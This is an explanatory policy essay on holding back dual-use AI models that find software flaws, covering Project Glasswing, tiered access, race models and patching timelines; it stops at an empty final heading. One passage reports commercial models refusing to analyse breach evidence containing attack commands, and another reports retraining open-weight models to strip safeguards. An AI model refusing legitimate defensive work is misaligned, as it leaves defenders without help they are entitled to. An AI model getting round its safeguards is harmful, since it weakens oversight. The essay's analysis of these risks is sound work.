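# Holding Back Dual-Use AI Releases: Governments, Developers and the Race over Timing

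## What it means to hold back a dual-use AI release

Holding back an AI release means delaying or restricting the sale of a finished model because it would help people who attack computer systems as well as people who protect them. Finding software flaws is the standard example of such a dual-use capability. The issue became practical in April 2026, when the US developer Anthropic declined to sell Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software flaws with little human help, and instead gave it to about fifty organisations under a programme named Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from that May, reports that the company and its partners had already found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Somebody has to decide who should get a model with this ability first, and for how long.

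The argument for delay is that it gives chosen defenders a head start, a period in which they have a capability and their adversaries do not. Defenders use this time for hardening, which means repairing and strengthening systems before an attacker can exploit their weaknesses. Sovereign hardening is when a state does this for its own networks and critical infrastructure before a capability spreads. For example, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a project called DROMOS that uses frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, to search government code. According to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, the DROMOS pilot found hundreds of possible flaws.

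A developer that holds back a model withholds only that model's advantage over the models other people already have. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-written at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found that by October 2025 AI systems could find, confirm and repair flaws in real software without human intervention. That was half a year before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

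### The stages of a release

A release has stages, and they differ mainly in who can still lose access.

| Stage | Who can use the model | Whom the developer can still cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Use inside the developer | The developer's own staff | Everyone |
| Government access | Agencies that test the model or use it on their own networks | Everyone, unless an agency holds its own copy |
| Trusted partners | Organisations that get the model before the public, usually to secure their own systems | Any partner, one at a time |
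| General release | Any paying customer, through the developer's service | Any customer, or all of them at once |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with a copy and the hardware to run it | Nobody |

The first row assumes that nobody steals the model. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes models that companies keep internal for months before releasing them to the public. A thief who copies one during that time gets the newest capability available, and the company can't recall the stolen copy, just as it can't recall a downloaded one.

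Governments do not always get access before trusted partners. In spring 2026, US developers previewed their strongest models with selected companies and with the government, according to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a strategy paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Trusted partners may also face limits on how they can use a model. OpenAI lowers the refusal rate for vetted defenders who look for flaws or check repairs, but its filters still block credential theft and the deployment of malicious software. From June 2026, it also required individual users of its most permissive models to switch on stronger account security. This matters because someone who steals a partner's password can gain the same access as the partner.

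General release usually means releasing a version with safeguards. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had good enough safeguards for a model of this class. A week later it announced a model of this class for the public, Claude Fable 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Fable 5 blocked some high-risk requests and passed those users to an older model, while members of the restricted programme could upgrade to a separate model, Mythos 5. The same family of models was therefore in both general and restricted release on the same day. The US government later ordered all access to both models suspended, which was possible because they ran on a service that someone could switch off.

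Nobody can do this to an open-weight model, whose parameters (the "weights") anyone can download and run. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight AI, points out that others can also retrain such a model to get round its built-in safeguards.

Cutting off a user at any stage does not take back what the user has learned. A partner that loses its account still has the list of flaws it found. A rival that has collected enough of a model's answers can still train its own model on them, a technique called distillation.

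### What hardening requires

In a hypothetical case, a free software library that opens compressed files uses the length written at the top of each file without checking it. A false length makes the library write past the memory it has reserved, and someone could craft a file that uses this error to run commands on the machine. Hospitals, banks and a tax office run products that contain the library. The flaw is called a zero-day because the library's maintainer does not yet know about it and so has not fixed it.

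A model reads the code and flags the faulty function, and then somebody has to confirm that the flaw is real, usually by building a file that triggers it. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved the rating. About one report in ten was a false alarm that a person still had to spend time checking.

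Next the finder tells the maintainer privately and publishes only after a set time or a fix, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The finder usually waits 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix if one comes sooner. The maintainer, who may well be a volunteer, writes the fix, which took two weeks on average for the serious flaws that Anthropic reported. The fix then needs testing because it can break the software it changes. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. Testing also matters because a fix may not work. Lbath and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw.

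Once the maintainer releases the new version, every company that built the library into a product has to release an update too, and users then have to install it. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that, in Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before. They had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on the US government's list of those under active attack, down from 38%. Adding two weeks to write the fix brings the total to 57 days, not counting any time for confirming, reporting or queueing. The two numbers come from different samples, so the sum is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a month's head start is too short even for one ordinary serious flaw.

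Thousands of flaw reports arrive at once, however. By 22 May 2026 maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic estimated it had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down. Anthropic noted that the 90-day disclosure period had barely begun and that it was probably missing some repairs made without announcement. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost nothing had been patched and that the company would not release the details outsiders needed to check its claims. Large firms that repair their own code do better than volunteers. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that those with early access more than doubled the flaws they disclosed, relative to excluded Chinese and Russian firms, without slower repairs or more exploitation, though the data do not show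 whether users installed the patches. The simulations in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) also suggest that faster discovery alone is not a sufficient defence, because attackers exploit the growing backlog of unrepaired flaws.

An attacker has less to do. They need to find the flaw, write an exploit (code that takes advantage of it), and use it on one machine without the fix. They do not care whether the hospital's other software still runs afterwards. The fix may even help them, because anyone can compare the old version with the new one and see what the maintainer changed. Sources disagree on how much AI has already shortened this work. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that AI has cut the time to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. Lbath and colleagues studied more than 300,000 public records covering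 a decade and found that disclosures more than doubled in 2026, but saw no noticeable change so far in the time from disclosure to attack. Their study is better evidence for the field as a whole, though it does not rule out that the fastest attackers have sped up.

Coordinated disclosure is safe only if nobody else is likely to find the flaw during the ninety days it is kept secret, and AI weakens that assumption. By one older estimate, outsiders rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year, but that estimate dates from a time when finding flaws took scarce skill. Two people who point similar models at the same library may well find the same flaw in the same week.

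Patching is also only part of hardening. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* cites the NCSC's latest annual report, in which 88% of incidents among large organisations began in one of four ways, including deceptive messages and the misuse of valid accounts. The energy sector still runs old systems that were not designed to connect to the internet. A list of newly found flaws does little to protect an operator who cannot install the fixes, or whose password is still the factory default.

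### Differential access

Defenders have to take more steps than attackers, so one answer is to let them start earlier. Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon, two policy researchers, coined the term differential access for this in a 2025 report. They mean shaping who gets AI with advanced cyber abilities in a way that favours defenders. This includes both refusing dangerous requests and getting the tools to defenders who would not otherwise have them.

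Their report matches the degree of restriction to the strength of the model. For weak capabilities, a developer promotes access and may even publish the weights. In the middle range, it manages access by tiers. Makers of operating systems and large security vendors get nearly everything with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms and independent researchers can use the model to build a demonstration exploit but not to plan an attack on a particular target. Everyone else gets a model that refuses dual-use requests. For the strongest capabilities, the developer denies access by default. It may make an exception for a handful of defenders, or it may run the model itself and either pass on the flaws it finds or stage mock attacks as a service. The report also suggests a common rule that would give major software makers a new tool 90 days before others.

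The report acknowledges that tiered access has considerable drawbacks. It requires identity checks, monitoring and decisions about who belongs in each tier. The defenders given access become targets for theft. Water utilities, schools and hospitals tend to be left out, though attackers already favour them and they have little money for security. Favouring some firms may also raise antitrust problems. Independent researchers lose the open access that has long let them catch other people's mistakes. Worst of all, strict limits can produce what the report calls an offensive overhang, in which most defenders go without the model while a hostile state builds or steals an equivalent.

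Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, returned to the idea after Anthropic had put much of it into practice. They still favour managed access, but they think a head start is worth little to a port authority or hospital that lacks the staff to use it, and they want governments to pay for tools and engineers. They liken the head start to an "adaptation buffer", a term Toner uses in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* for the limited time between the first demonstration of a capability and its spread to bad actors. On this view, the capability will spread anyway, and the only choice is how to use the time before it does.

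### Three contests over one date

No single party controls how long a release is held back. The timing depends on contests between developers, between states, and between a state and its own developers.

A company that holds back a model while a rival sells one loses customers. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure a month after Mythos Preview appeared. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) described the two models as roughly level, with Mythos narrowly ahead in one major test. Competition can also give a company a reason to withhold a model, because a model that speeds up its own research is worth keeping from competitors. The company can then describe its secrecy as caution.

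States want to harden their own systems before a rival state has the same capability, so they care about catch-up time, which is how long a rival needs to obtain something comparable to what the developer has withheld. Estimates vary, partly because they measure different rivals. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. CSIS reported that most assessments put China either at that level already or slightly less than a year away. Ee and Kraprayoon put open-weight models about eight months behind the frontier. The Knight First Amendment Institute published a shorter estimate for publicly available models in general, a few months at most, and concluded that resilience should come before restriction. Open-weight models also matter to states. According to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, Russian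 hackers have been retraining open models for intelligence work instead of building their own. Even the longest of these estimates allows only a few rounds of the 57-day cycle above.

Governments and their own developers disagree over who sets the release date. Officials want a first look (the right or privilege of seeing a capability or finding before others do) and time to act on it. CSIS supports the 30-day pre-release review that a June 2026 US executive order called for. Developers want a date they can plan around and usually want to choose their own partners. The Trump administration also holds that the country must maintain or quicken its pace in AI to outcompete China, so the same officials may press a company to develop AI faster while delaying its sale.

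Agencies within a state may also disagree about whether to repair the flaws. Those that defend its networks want every flaw repaired, while its spies may want some left open so they can break into systems such as a foreign ministry's. The US government weighs these claims through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and the spies sometimes win. The National Security Agency used a flaw in Microsoft's Windows, under the name EternalBlue, from at least 2012 until Microsoft repaired it in 2017. A government with a first look at what a frontier model finds faces that choice for thousands of flaws. Delaying general release gives the defenders time to make repairs and keeps other people from finding the flaws that the spies would like to use.

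## Why waiting is costly and when it pays

A developer that holds back a model loses customers immediately, while the benefit comes later and goes mostly to other people. Several formal models describe this trade-off, and the simplest needs only two developers and a few invented numbers.

### Two developers with the same model

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each finished a model, and both models find software flaws equally well. Each developer can sell now or wait three months while hospitals, banks and software makers repair their systems. The customers are worth $200 million in total. If both developers release on the same day, they split this evenly. If one goes first, it gets $140 million and leaves $60 million for the other, because customers who have built products on one model seldom switch. If either developer sells before the repairs are done, the resulting wave of attacks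 costs each of them $30 million in lawsuits, lost trust and new rules.

| Earnings in $ million | B waits | B sells now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 100, B 100 | A 30, B 110 |
| A sells now | A 110, B 30 | A 70, B 70 |

If B waits, A earns 110 by selling now and 100 by waiting. If B sells now, A earns 70 by selling and 30 by waiting. A does better by selling now whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore sell and earn 70 each, even though neither has misjudged the danger and both would rather have waited and earned 100 each.

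Worse attacks only sometimes persuade developers to wait. If the damage to each developer rises from 30 to 50, selling first while the rival waits earns only 90, so two developers that trust each other will wait. But if A expects B to sell now, A earns 50 by selling and 10 by waiting. The difference is still 40, because A suffers the attacks either way. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the cancellation effect, in which a cost that falls equally on every player drops out of the comparison between acting and waiting. Tan studies the race to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do everything the human mind can. Second place in that race is worth almost nothing, and Tan concludes that even a serious accident would not slow it.

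Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the shared cost exceeds the advantage of moving first. In the example, that threshold is $40 million. The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about what players expect. Abraham and colleagues model players who have not yet begun to race and can still choose restraint together, so a developer that believes its rival will wait has a reason to wait too if the shared damage is large enough. Tan models players who already expect their rival to sell, which removes that reason however large the damage is.

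Tan suggests two remedies that both work in the example. Under prize-sharing, the first mover gives its rival part of its winnings. If A has to pass $15 million to B, going first earns $95 million and waiting earns $100 million, so if both developers are waiting, neither gains by going first. Under private liability, each early seller pays for harm itself. If a developer would have to pay more than $40 million on top of the shared damage, waiting is better whatever its rival does, because it avoids that payment.

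*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the pressure to race into three parts: money is worth more now than later, some of the harm falls on others, and there is a prize to take from the rival. The first two would push a developer to sell even if it had no rival.

### Two states in the same position

The table and the result stay the same if each player is a state with one developer and the numbers are gains to the country. But if both developers are in the same country, its government can order them both to wait three months, and each earns 100 instead of 70. Developers may welcome the order because it also binds their rival.

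If B is abroad, the order applies only to A. B sells because selling gets it 110 rather than 100. A's country gets 30 instead of the 70 it would get without the order, and the attacks happen anyway because attackers can use B's model. When a foreign developer is equally advanced, a government that restrains only its own developer does worse than one that does nothing.

This changes if B has nothing comparable to sell yet. If B is eight months behind and A's government orders a three-month wait, A loses only three months of sales. If it orders ten months, B releases after eight, and the last two months protect nobody. The time B needs to catch up is therefore the upper limit on a useful delay, and A's government has to guess it in advance.

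B's release date does not settle the question either. A's government can let its own agencies use a model while forbidding its sale, so a delay need not slow sovereign hardening. B's government can do the same without outsiders seeing it, and so may have the capability months before B sells anything.

The case for an order depends on an uncertain guess about the foreign rival, so anyone who wants to sell now gains by making that rival look close. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that US officials and AI firms use the race with China in this way to justify light rules at home, and calls the result the Regulation Sacrifice. The rival may really be close, and the table shows how much is lost by restraining one's own developer in that case. But this is a factual claim about catch-up time, which a government can check before acting on it.

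Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that voluntary pauses by industry cannot end the rivalry because governments see AI as a route to military dominance. They expect states to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, much as nuclear powers deter each other from attacking. Such a threat may work against an open bid for dominance, but a state seems unlikely to sabotage a foreign data centre just because a company there plans to sell a tool that finds software bugs.

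### What the race models prove

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early formal model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. An enmity parameter measures how much each team minds losing to another. When enmity is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

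If all teams know each other's ability, the best team wins, and its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.5, the same lead gives a safety level of 0.6. The model covers skimping on precautions and not release dates, but a lead helps in the same way in both settings, because a developer that is further ahead can be more cautious.

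More teams usually raise the risk of disaster. Suppose abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, enmity is at its maximum, and no team knows any team's ability, including its own. The chance of disaster is then 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If the teams know all the abilities, these figures rise to 67% and 83%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind takes more risks.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach the opposite conclusion, that information about a rival's progress can make both firms safer. They wrote after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that developers slow down so that safety work could catch up. In their model, two firms choose a speed at every moment while a safety threshold advances steadily. Whenever the leading firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends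 their profits. If one firm speeds up, the other can see it and respond by racing, and this threat can keep both slow. If firms can hide their newest models for a while, a firm that cheats builds a larger lead before the other reacts, which weakens the threat. In the older model, each team chooses only once, so it cannot use what it learns to punish a rival. Developers release models repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's version seems closer to their situation. Their model also implies that keeping new models internal for months is itself a problem, because it hides progress from rivals.

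Their main result is that whether firms race or hold back depends on how dangerous racing is. In one worked case, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Only racing is stable if the effective risk of disaster in a race is below 0.5, and only lasting restraint is stable if it is above 1. In between, either can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. At a risk of 0.9, a leader that slows down alone until its rival catches up earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, against 0.3448 if it keeps racing. That difference of only about 1.5% is enough to make it keep racing.

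A wave of hacking would not permanently end a developer's profits, so the developers of a model that finds software flaws probably face too little risk themselves to keep holding it back without outside help.

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models two competing firms whose AI systems improve over time and do less harm as they improve. In Qi's numerical example, the first firm to release takes 70% of the market. A firm without a rival would release at time 2.40, in arbitrary units, and the best date for society is 2.64. With a rival, release comes at 0.38, when the system has reached about 32% of its final quality instead of 93%. Each firm would like to wait but expects the other to release just before it does, so the release date moves earlier until going first is worth no more than going second.

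Qi's equations show that the first release comes too early, but they don't support all of the preprint's other claims. Qi has both firms release at 0.38, yet at that date the second firm would earn about 0.15 by matching the first and 0.21 by waiting until 2.40, so it should wait.

A more serious problem affects what Qi calls the paper's most striking result, that compulsory waiting periods backfire. Qi assumes that a firm must stop improving its model when it announces it, then wait a fixed time before release. Qi argues that firms will announce earlier by exactly the length of the wait, and so release a worse model on the same date as before. But in the appendix the wait shrinks the payoffs from going first and going second by the same factor, which cancels out. The firms therefore announce at 0.38, the same point at which they would have released without the rule. The model comes out later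 and no worse, which is what a regulator would want. Qi also accepts that a delay improves quality if the firm can keep working during it. In Qi's analysis, harm depends only on the quality of the AI, not on how many outsiders have repaired their systems, so the paper leaves out the main reason to give them a head start.

Qi is more useful on promises, arguing that a promise to wait changes the outcome only if others can see a breach and punish it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if its safety measures fell behind. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals carried on. Kaplan's scenario matches the cell of the two-developer table where A waits alone and earns 30.

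### A head start for defenders only

In the race models, the modeller picks a number for the harm from an early release. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, derive that harm from a contest over particular flaws. In their model, a developer first commits to a release policy, then a defender and an adversary work on the same flaws, each taking one action per week.

The defender finds a flaw, then writes, tests and ships a fix. The fix reaches another 11% of machines each week, so full coverage takes nine weeks. The adversary can build an exploit from a flaw it finds itself or from the fix. It can then attack every week, and the damage depends on the share of machines still without the fix.

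Each action has a fixed chance of succeeding in a given week, its capability rate. The rate depends on which AI model the player is using:

| Chance of success per week | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw (both sides) | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Write an exploit | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Work backwards from a fix | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Write a fix | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
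| Test a fix | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

Landolt and colleagues estimated these rates, which nobody has measured, using a panel of five simulated experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. GPT-5.1 played all five roles and was given the same benchmark results for each. The estimates varied a fair amount. For writing an exploit with Mythos Preview, the mean was 0.26 and the standard deviation was 0.08.

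An action with a one-in-four chance of being completed each week takes four weeks on average, so weekly rates can be converted into average times. For a single flaw, if both sides use Mythos Preview, the adversary needs about 7 weeks to build an exploit from its own discovery, and the defender needs about 10 weeks to ship a fix. If both used GPT-4o, the defender would have been slightly faster, at 35 weeks against 39. Better models speed up both sides, but they have sped up exploit writing the most, and installing the fix still takes nine weeks.

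The developer has three policies to choose from:

- **Public release:** the defender and the adversary get the new model on the same day.
- **Pre-release:** the defender gets it at once, and the adversary gets it a chosen number of weeks later, when it becomes public.
- **Embargo:** neither gets it during the 48 weeks of the game, and both keep the previous model.

The developer's payoff is the defender's welfare minus a penalty for each week the adversary goes without the model. The defender's welfare is the negative of the damage it suffers, minus a small penalty for each action. Landolt and colleagues set the weekly penalty for waiting at 0.05, on a scale where one attack on a completely unpatched flaw does 1 unit of damage.

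When the attacker and defender always have the same model, better models help the defender only a little. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defender's welfare improves from −13.79 to −13.22. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

Pre-release lets the defender finish before the adversary. A defender with Mythos Preview still needs about 10 weeks for one flaw, but an adversary limited to Opus 4.6 now needs almost 12. With two flaws, the developer's best choice is a 24-week head start. Attack frequency then falls from 0.34 to 0.27, back to its level under GPT-4o. The defender's welfare is 3.48 higher than under public release, and the developer's cost of waiting is 1.2.

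The authors also drew new rates at random from the range of the panel's estimates, 150 times for each step from one model to the next, assuming a single flaw. Pre-release was the best policy in 95% of the draws for Mythos Preview and in at least 80% for each earlier step. Within the model, the case for some head start is therefore fairly robust, but the best length is much less certain. A higher weekly cost of waiting shortens the best window, and there are no public data on that cost. With one flaw instead of two, the best window is only 12 weeks. Real maintainers face hundreds of flaws at once, which suggests that they need longer still, but the calculations grow so quickly that the authors stop at three.

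Some assumptions favor the defender. The defender is assumed to see exactly how far the adversary has got, which no real defender can. Most importantly, the adversary is assumed to have only the older model until the window closes, though OpenAI had a model comparable to Mythos Preview within a month. The 168 days are therefore an estimate of how long defenders need, assuming adversaries don't get a newer model before then.

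### When adversaries can catch up

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) drops that assumption. A state agency or a rich criminal group can steal a model, distil it, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign equivalent, but a volunteer who maintains a software library usually can't. Restriction may therefore delay the volunteer longer than the agency or the criminal group.

Commey calculates the chance that a head start works, meaning that the chosen defenders have their protection running before adversaries get a substitute and before the model becomes public. The deployment rate m is how fast defenders turn access into working protection, so a rate of 2.5 per year means they take about five months on average. The catch-up rate s is how fast adversaries get a substitute, and t is the length of the window before public release, in years. Commey assumes that each side finishes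 at a random moment, with a constant chance of finishing in any given week if it has not already.

The chance that the defenders are still unfinished after a time u is e^(−mu), and for the adversaries it is e^(−su). Multiplying the two gives e^(−(m+s)u), the chance that both are still working. The defenders win at that moment if they finish in the next instant, which has probability m times the length of the instant. Adding up all the instants from 0 to t gives:

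P = m/(m+s) × (1 − e^(−(m+s)t))

The first part is the chance that the defenders would beat the adversaries if there were no deadline. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the model becomes public.

In Commey's baseline, m is 2.5 and s is 0.95, so adversaries take a little over a year on average. The first part is 2.5/3.45, or 0.725. For a 30-day window, t is 0.082, the second part is 0.247, and the chance of success is about 18%. For three months, the second part is 0.578 and the chance is about 42%. The table also shows what happens when one input changes, and includes Commey's example with slow defenders and fast adversaries.

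| Inputs | 30 days | 3 months | 168 days | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (m = 2.5, s = 0.95) | 18% | 42% | 58% | 70% |
| Defenders twice as fast (m = 5) | 33% | 65% | 79% | 84% |
| Adversaries catch up in four months on average (s = 3) | 17% | 34% | 42% | 45% |
| Slow defenders, fast adversaries (m = 0.5, s = 4) | 3% | 8% | 10% | 11% |

In the last example, even a full year gives the defenders only an 11% chance of finishing in time, and an endless window would hardly improve on that because the adversaries nearly always catch up first. The adversaries' speed makes little difference when the window is short. Over 30 days, cutting their average catch-up time from more than a year to four months lowers the defenders' chance only from 18% to 17%, while doubling the defenders' speed raises it to 33%. This supports Ee and Kraprayoon's call for governments to pay for engineers, at least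 when the head start is only a month.

Commey chose these inputs as illustrations rather than estimating them from data, and says nobody has measured the real values. The baseline catch-up time is longer than most published estimates, which favours defenders. The formula describes one typical organisation, or the expected share of many similar ones, and it leaves out fixes that fail and partners that leak the model.

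Organisations outside the programme also lose out while they wait. In Commey's baseline, they take about 1.4 years on average to find a substitute. After one year of restriction, sophisticated adversaries have a 61% chance of having found one, compared with 50% for the excluded defenders. Restriction gives an advantage in access to whichever side finds substitutes faster. In one of Commey's examples, immediate release would add 3.7 times as much capability to the adversaries as to the defenders. Almost any restriction works against opportunistic attackers, who can get the model only if it is released.

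Commey compares four policies: permanent controlled access, a head start for chosen defenders followed by publication of the weights, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with almost no safeguards. In the baseline, the head start does best by a narrow margin, and its best length is 1.72 years. Commey warns against taking this as advice, partly because the model caps the head start at two years. Publication also means open weights, which is a bigger step than general release.

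Commey then varied thirteen inputs together across 2,048 combinations. Immediate publication with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, the head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publication with hardly any safeguards in 6.8%. These shares depend on the combinations Commey chose to test and do not measure how likely each policy is to be right. Controlled access came out best in 32.3% of combinations when the input ranges were wider and in 7.7% when they were narrower.

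How the winner changes with the conditions is more informative than the totals. Controlled access wins 25.3% of the combinations in which adversaries catch up most slowly and 12.9% of those in which they catch up fastest. It wins 2.5% of those with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% of those with the most. Safeguarded publication's share rises from 26.8% to 60.4% as scattered defenders become more productive with the model. So the case for holding a model back depends at least as much on casual attackers, whom a delay stops, as on foreign states, which it may not stop.

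Once a hostile state has an equivalent model, holding back one's own does not reduce that state's capability. It can still keep the tool from casual attackers, but it also hampers defenders, as a case from July 2026 suggests. When the model-hosting company Hugging Face was investigating a break-in, commercial AI models refused to analyse the evidence because it contained real attack commands. The company finished the work with an open-weight model on its own machines.

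### Whose interest the delay serves

The developer in *The Oracle's Gambit* counts the defender's losses in full as its own. Even so, Landolt and colleagues warn that it can delay release for less time than is best for society, because it also counts its own losses from waiting. Real companies capture less of the benefit. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. The supplier may spend too little on safety because it does not receive the full value of what it spends. Waiting while others patch their systems presents a similar problem, since a hospital that avoids an attack does not share its savings with the developer.

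Commey points to the opposite error, in which a developer restricts a model more than society would want. Whether or not restricted access makes anyone safer, it protects the developer's subscription income, keeps customers dependent, and gives the developer usage data and control over the products others build on its model.

Suppose that another six months of restriction earns a developer $50 million more than general release would, mostly by charging the same customers higher prices. The restriction also prevents $20 million of damage by casual attackers but exposes excluded defenders to $60 million of attacks they could have stopped with access. Society is $40 million worse off, leaving aside the money that only moves from customers to the developer. If the developer bears a tenth of the damage from attacks, it still gains $46 million, which is the extra $50 million plus $2 million for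 the attacks prevented minus $6 million for the attacks allowed.

Developers are more likely to release too soon when waiting costs them money, and too late when waiting makes them money. A company with a close rival and a mass-market product will tend to release too soon, while a company that is alone at the frontier and can charge trusted partners a high price may wait too long. A company that is behind may also publish its model's weights for free to undercut a competitor's product, while other people bear the harm from misuse.

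A developer's choice of date is therefore weak evidence about how long a delay should last. Commey recommends tying release to milestones, such as tested fixes, protected systems and help for organisations that could not install the fixes alone. Missed milestones would also show that a head start is not working, whereas a fixed date passes even if nobody has patched anything.

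## Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and launched Project Glasswing for the partners allowed to use it. Sixty-three days later, on 9 June, it began selling a safeguarded model of the same class to everyone. During that time, Anthropic and its partners found serious flaws much faster than anyone could repair them, and by November the repairs were still far behind.

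### Why Anthropic held the model back

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Project Glasswing to Use AI to Fix Software Bugs With AI* reported that Anthropic had not trained Claude Mythos Preview specifically for security work, and attributed its security skills to a general ability to write and understand code. That makes these skills hard to leave out, since many customers pay for good coding.

In its announcement, Anthropic argued that defenders needed to start early because the model beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, other developers would soon have models as good, and some of them might release theirs carelessly. The company gave three examples. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. In the video software FFmpeg, it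 found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had hit five million times. In Linux, it combined several flaws to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. The maintainers had fixed all of these flaws before the announcement.

Outsiders could check at least one of these claims. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026), an independent software developer, found the OpenBSD fix in the public records. It was dated 25 March, and the surrounding code was 27 years old, as claimed. Willison remarked that calling your own model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but thought the caution was justified this time.

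Mythos Preview improved most over the previous model at writing exploits. Anthropic had asked Claude Opus 4.6, its next-best model, to turn flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed these flaws, so the experiment did not test the ability to find new ones.

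Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to restrict the model's release, according to *Overview*, hugobowne's summary of the technical document that accompanied the model. Anthropic said it had been talking to US officials about the model but did not mention any order from them.

### Who got access and what it cost

Anthropic named eleven outside organisations as launch partners. Most were technology companies, such as Microsoft, Apple, Google and Nvidia, but the group also included the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. They could use it to scan their own code and open-source code, and to test their systems the way an attacker would. Google also builds frontier models, so Anthropic was giving a direct competitor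 access to its strongest model.

Anthropic promised partners up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, they would pay $25 for every million tokens (pieces of words) the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. The company also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, because they pay for its own service. They can't be used for wages, and the cash, which could pay people to check reports or write fixes, was a twenty-fifth of the credits' maximum value. The Atlantic Council reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and four others had already provided a separate $12.5 million for the same kind of work through the Linux Foundation in March.

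The larger cost was presumably the sales Anthropic gave up, which its announcements do not estimate.

### What the partners found in their own code

Most partners each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month, bringing the total to more than ten thousand. The internet services company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Many of the flaws still had no fix, so the partners did not publish the details, and outsiders cannot check the total.

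Mozilla's figure is more useful because it counts repairs. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. Other partners also shipped more fixes, and one release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained over five times the usual number.

These companies repair code they own, with staff they employ. Anthropic reported in its May update that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The company said this was faster than its open-source work largely because the businesses were fixing their own code. Owning the code seems to have mattered at least as much to the speed of repair as the strength of the model.

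### Why the open-source counts differ

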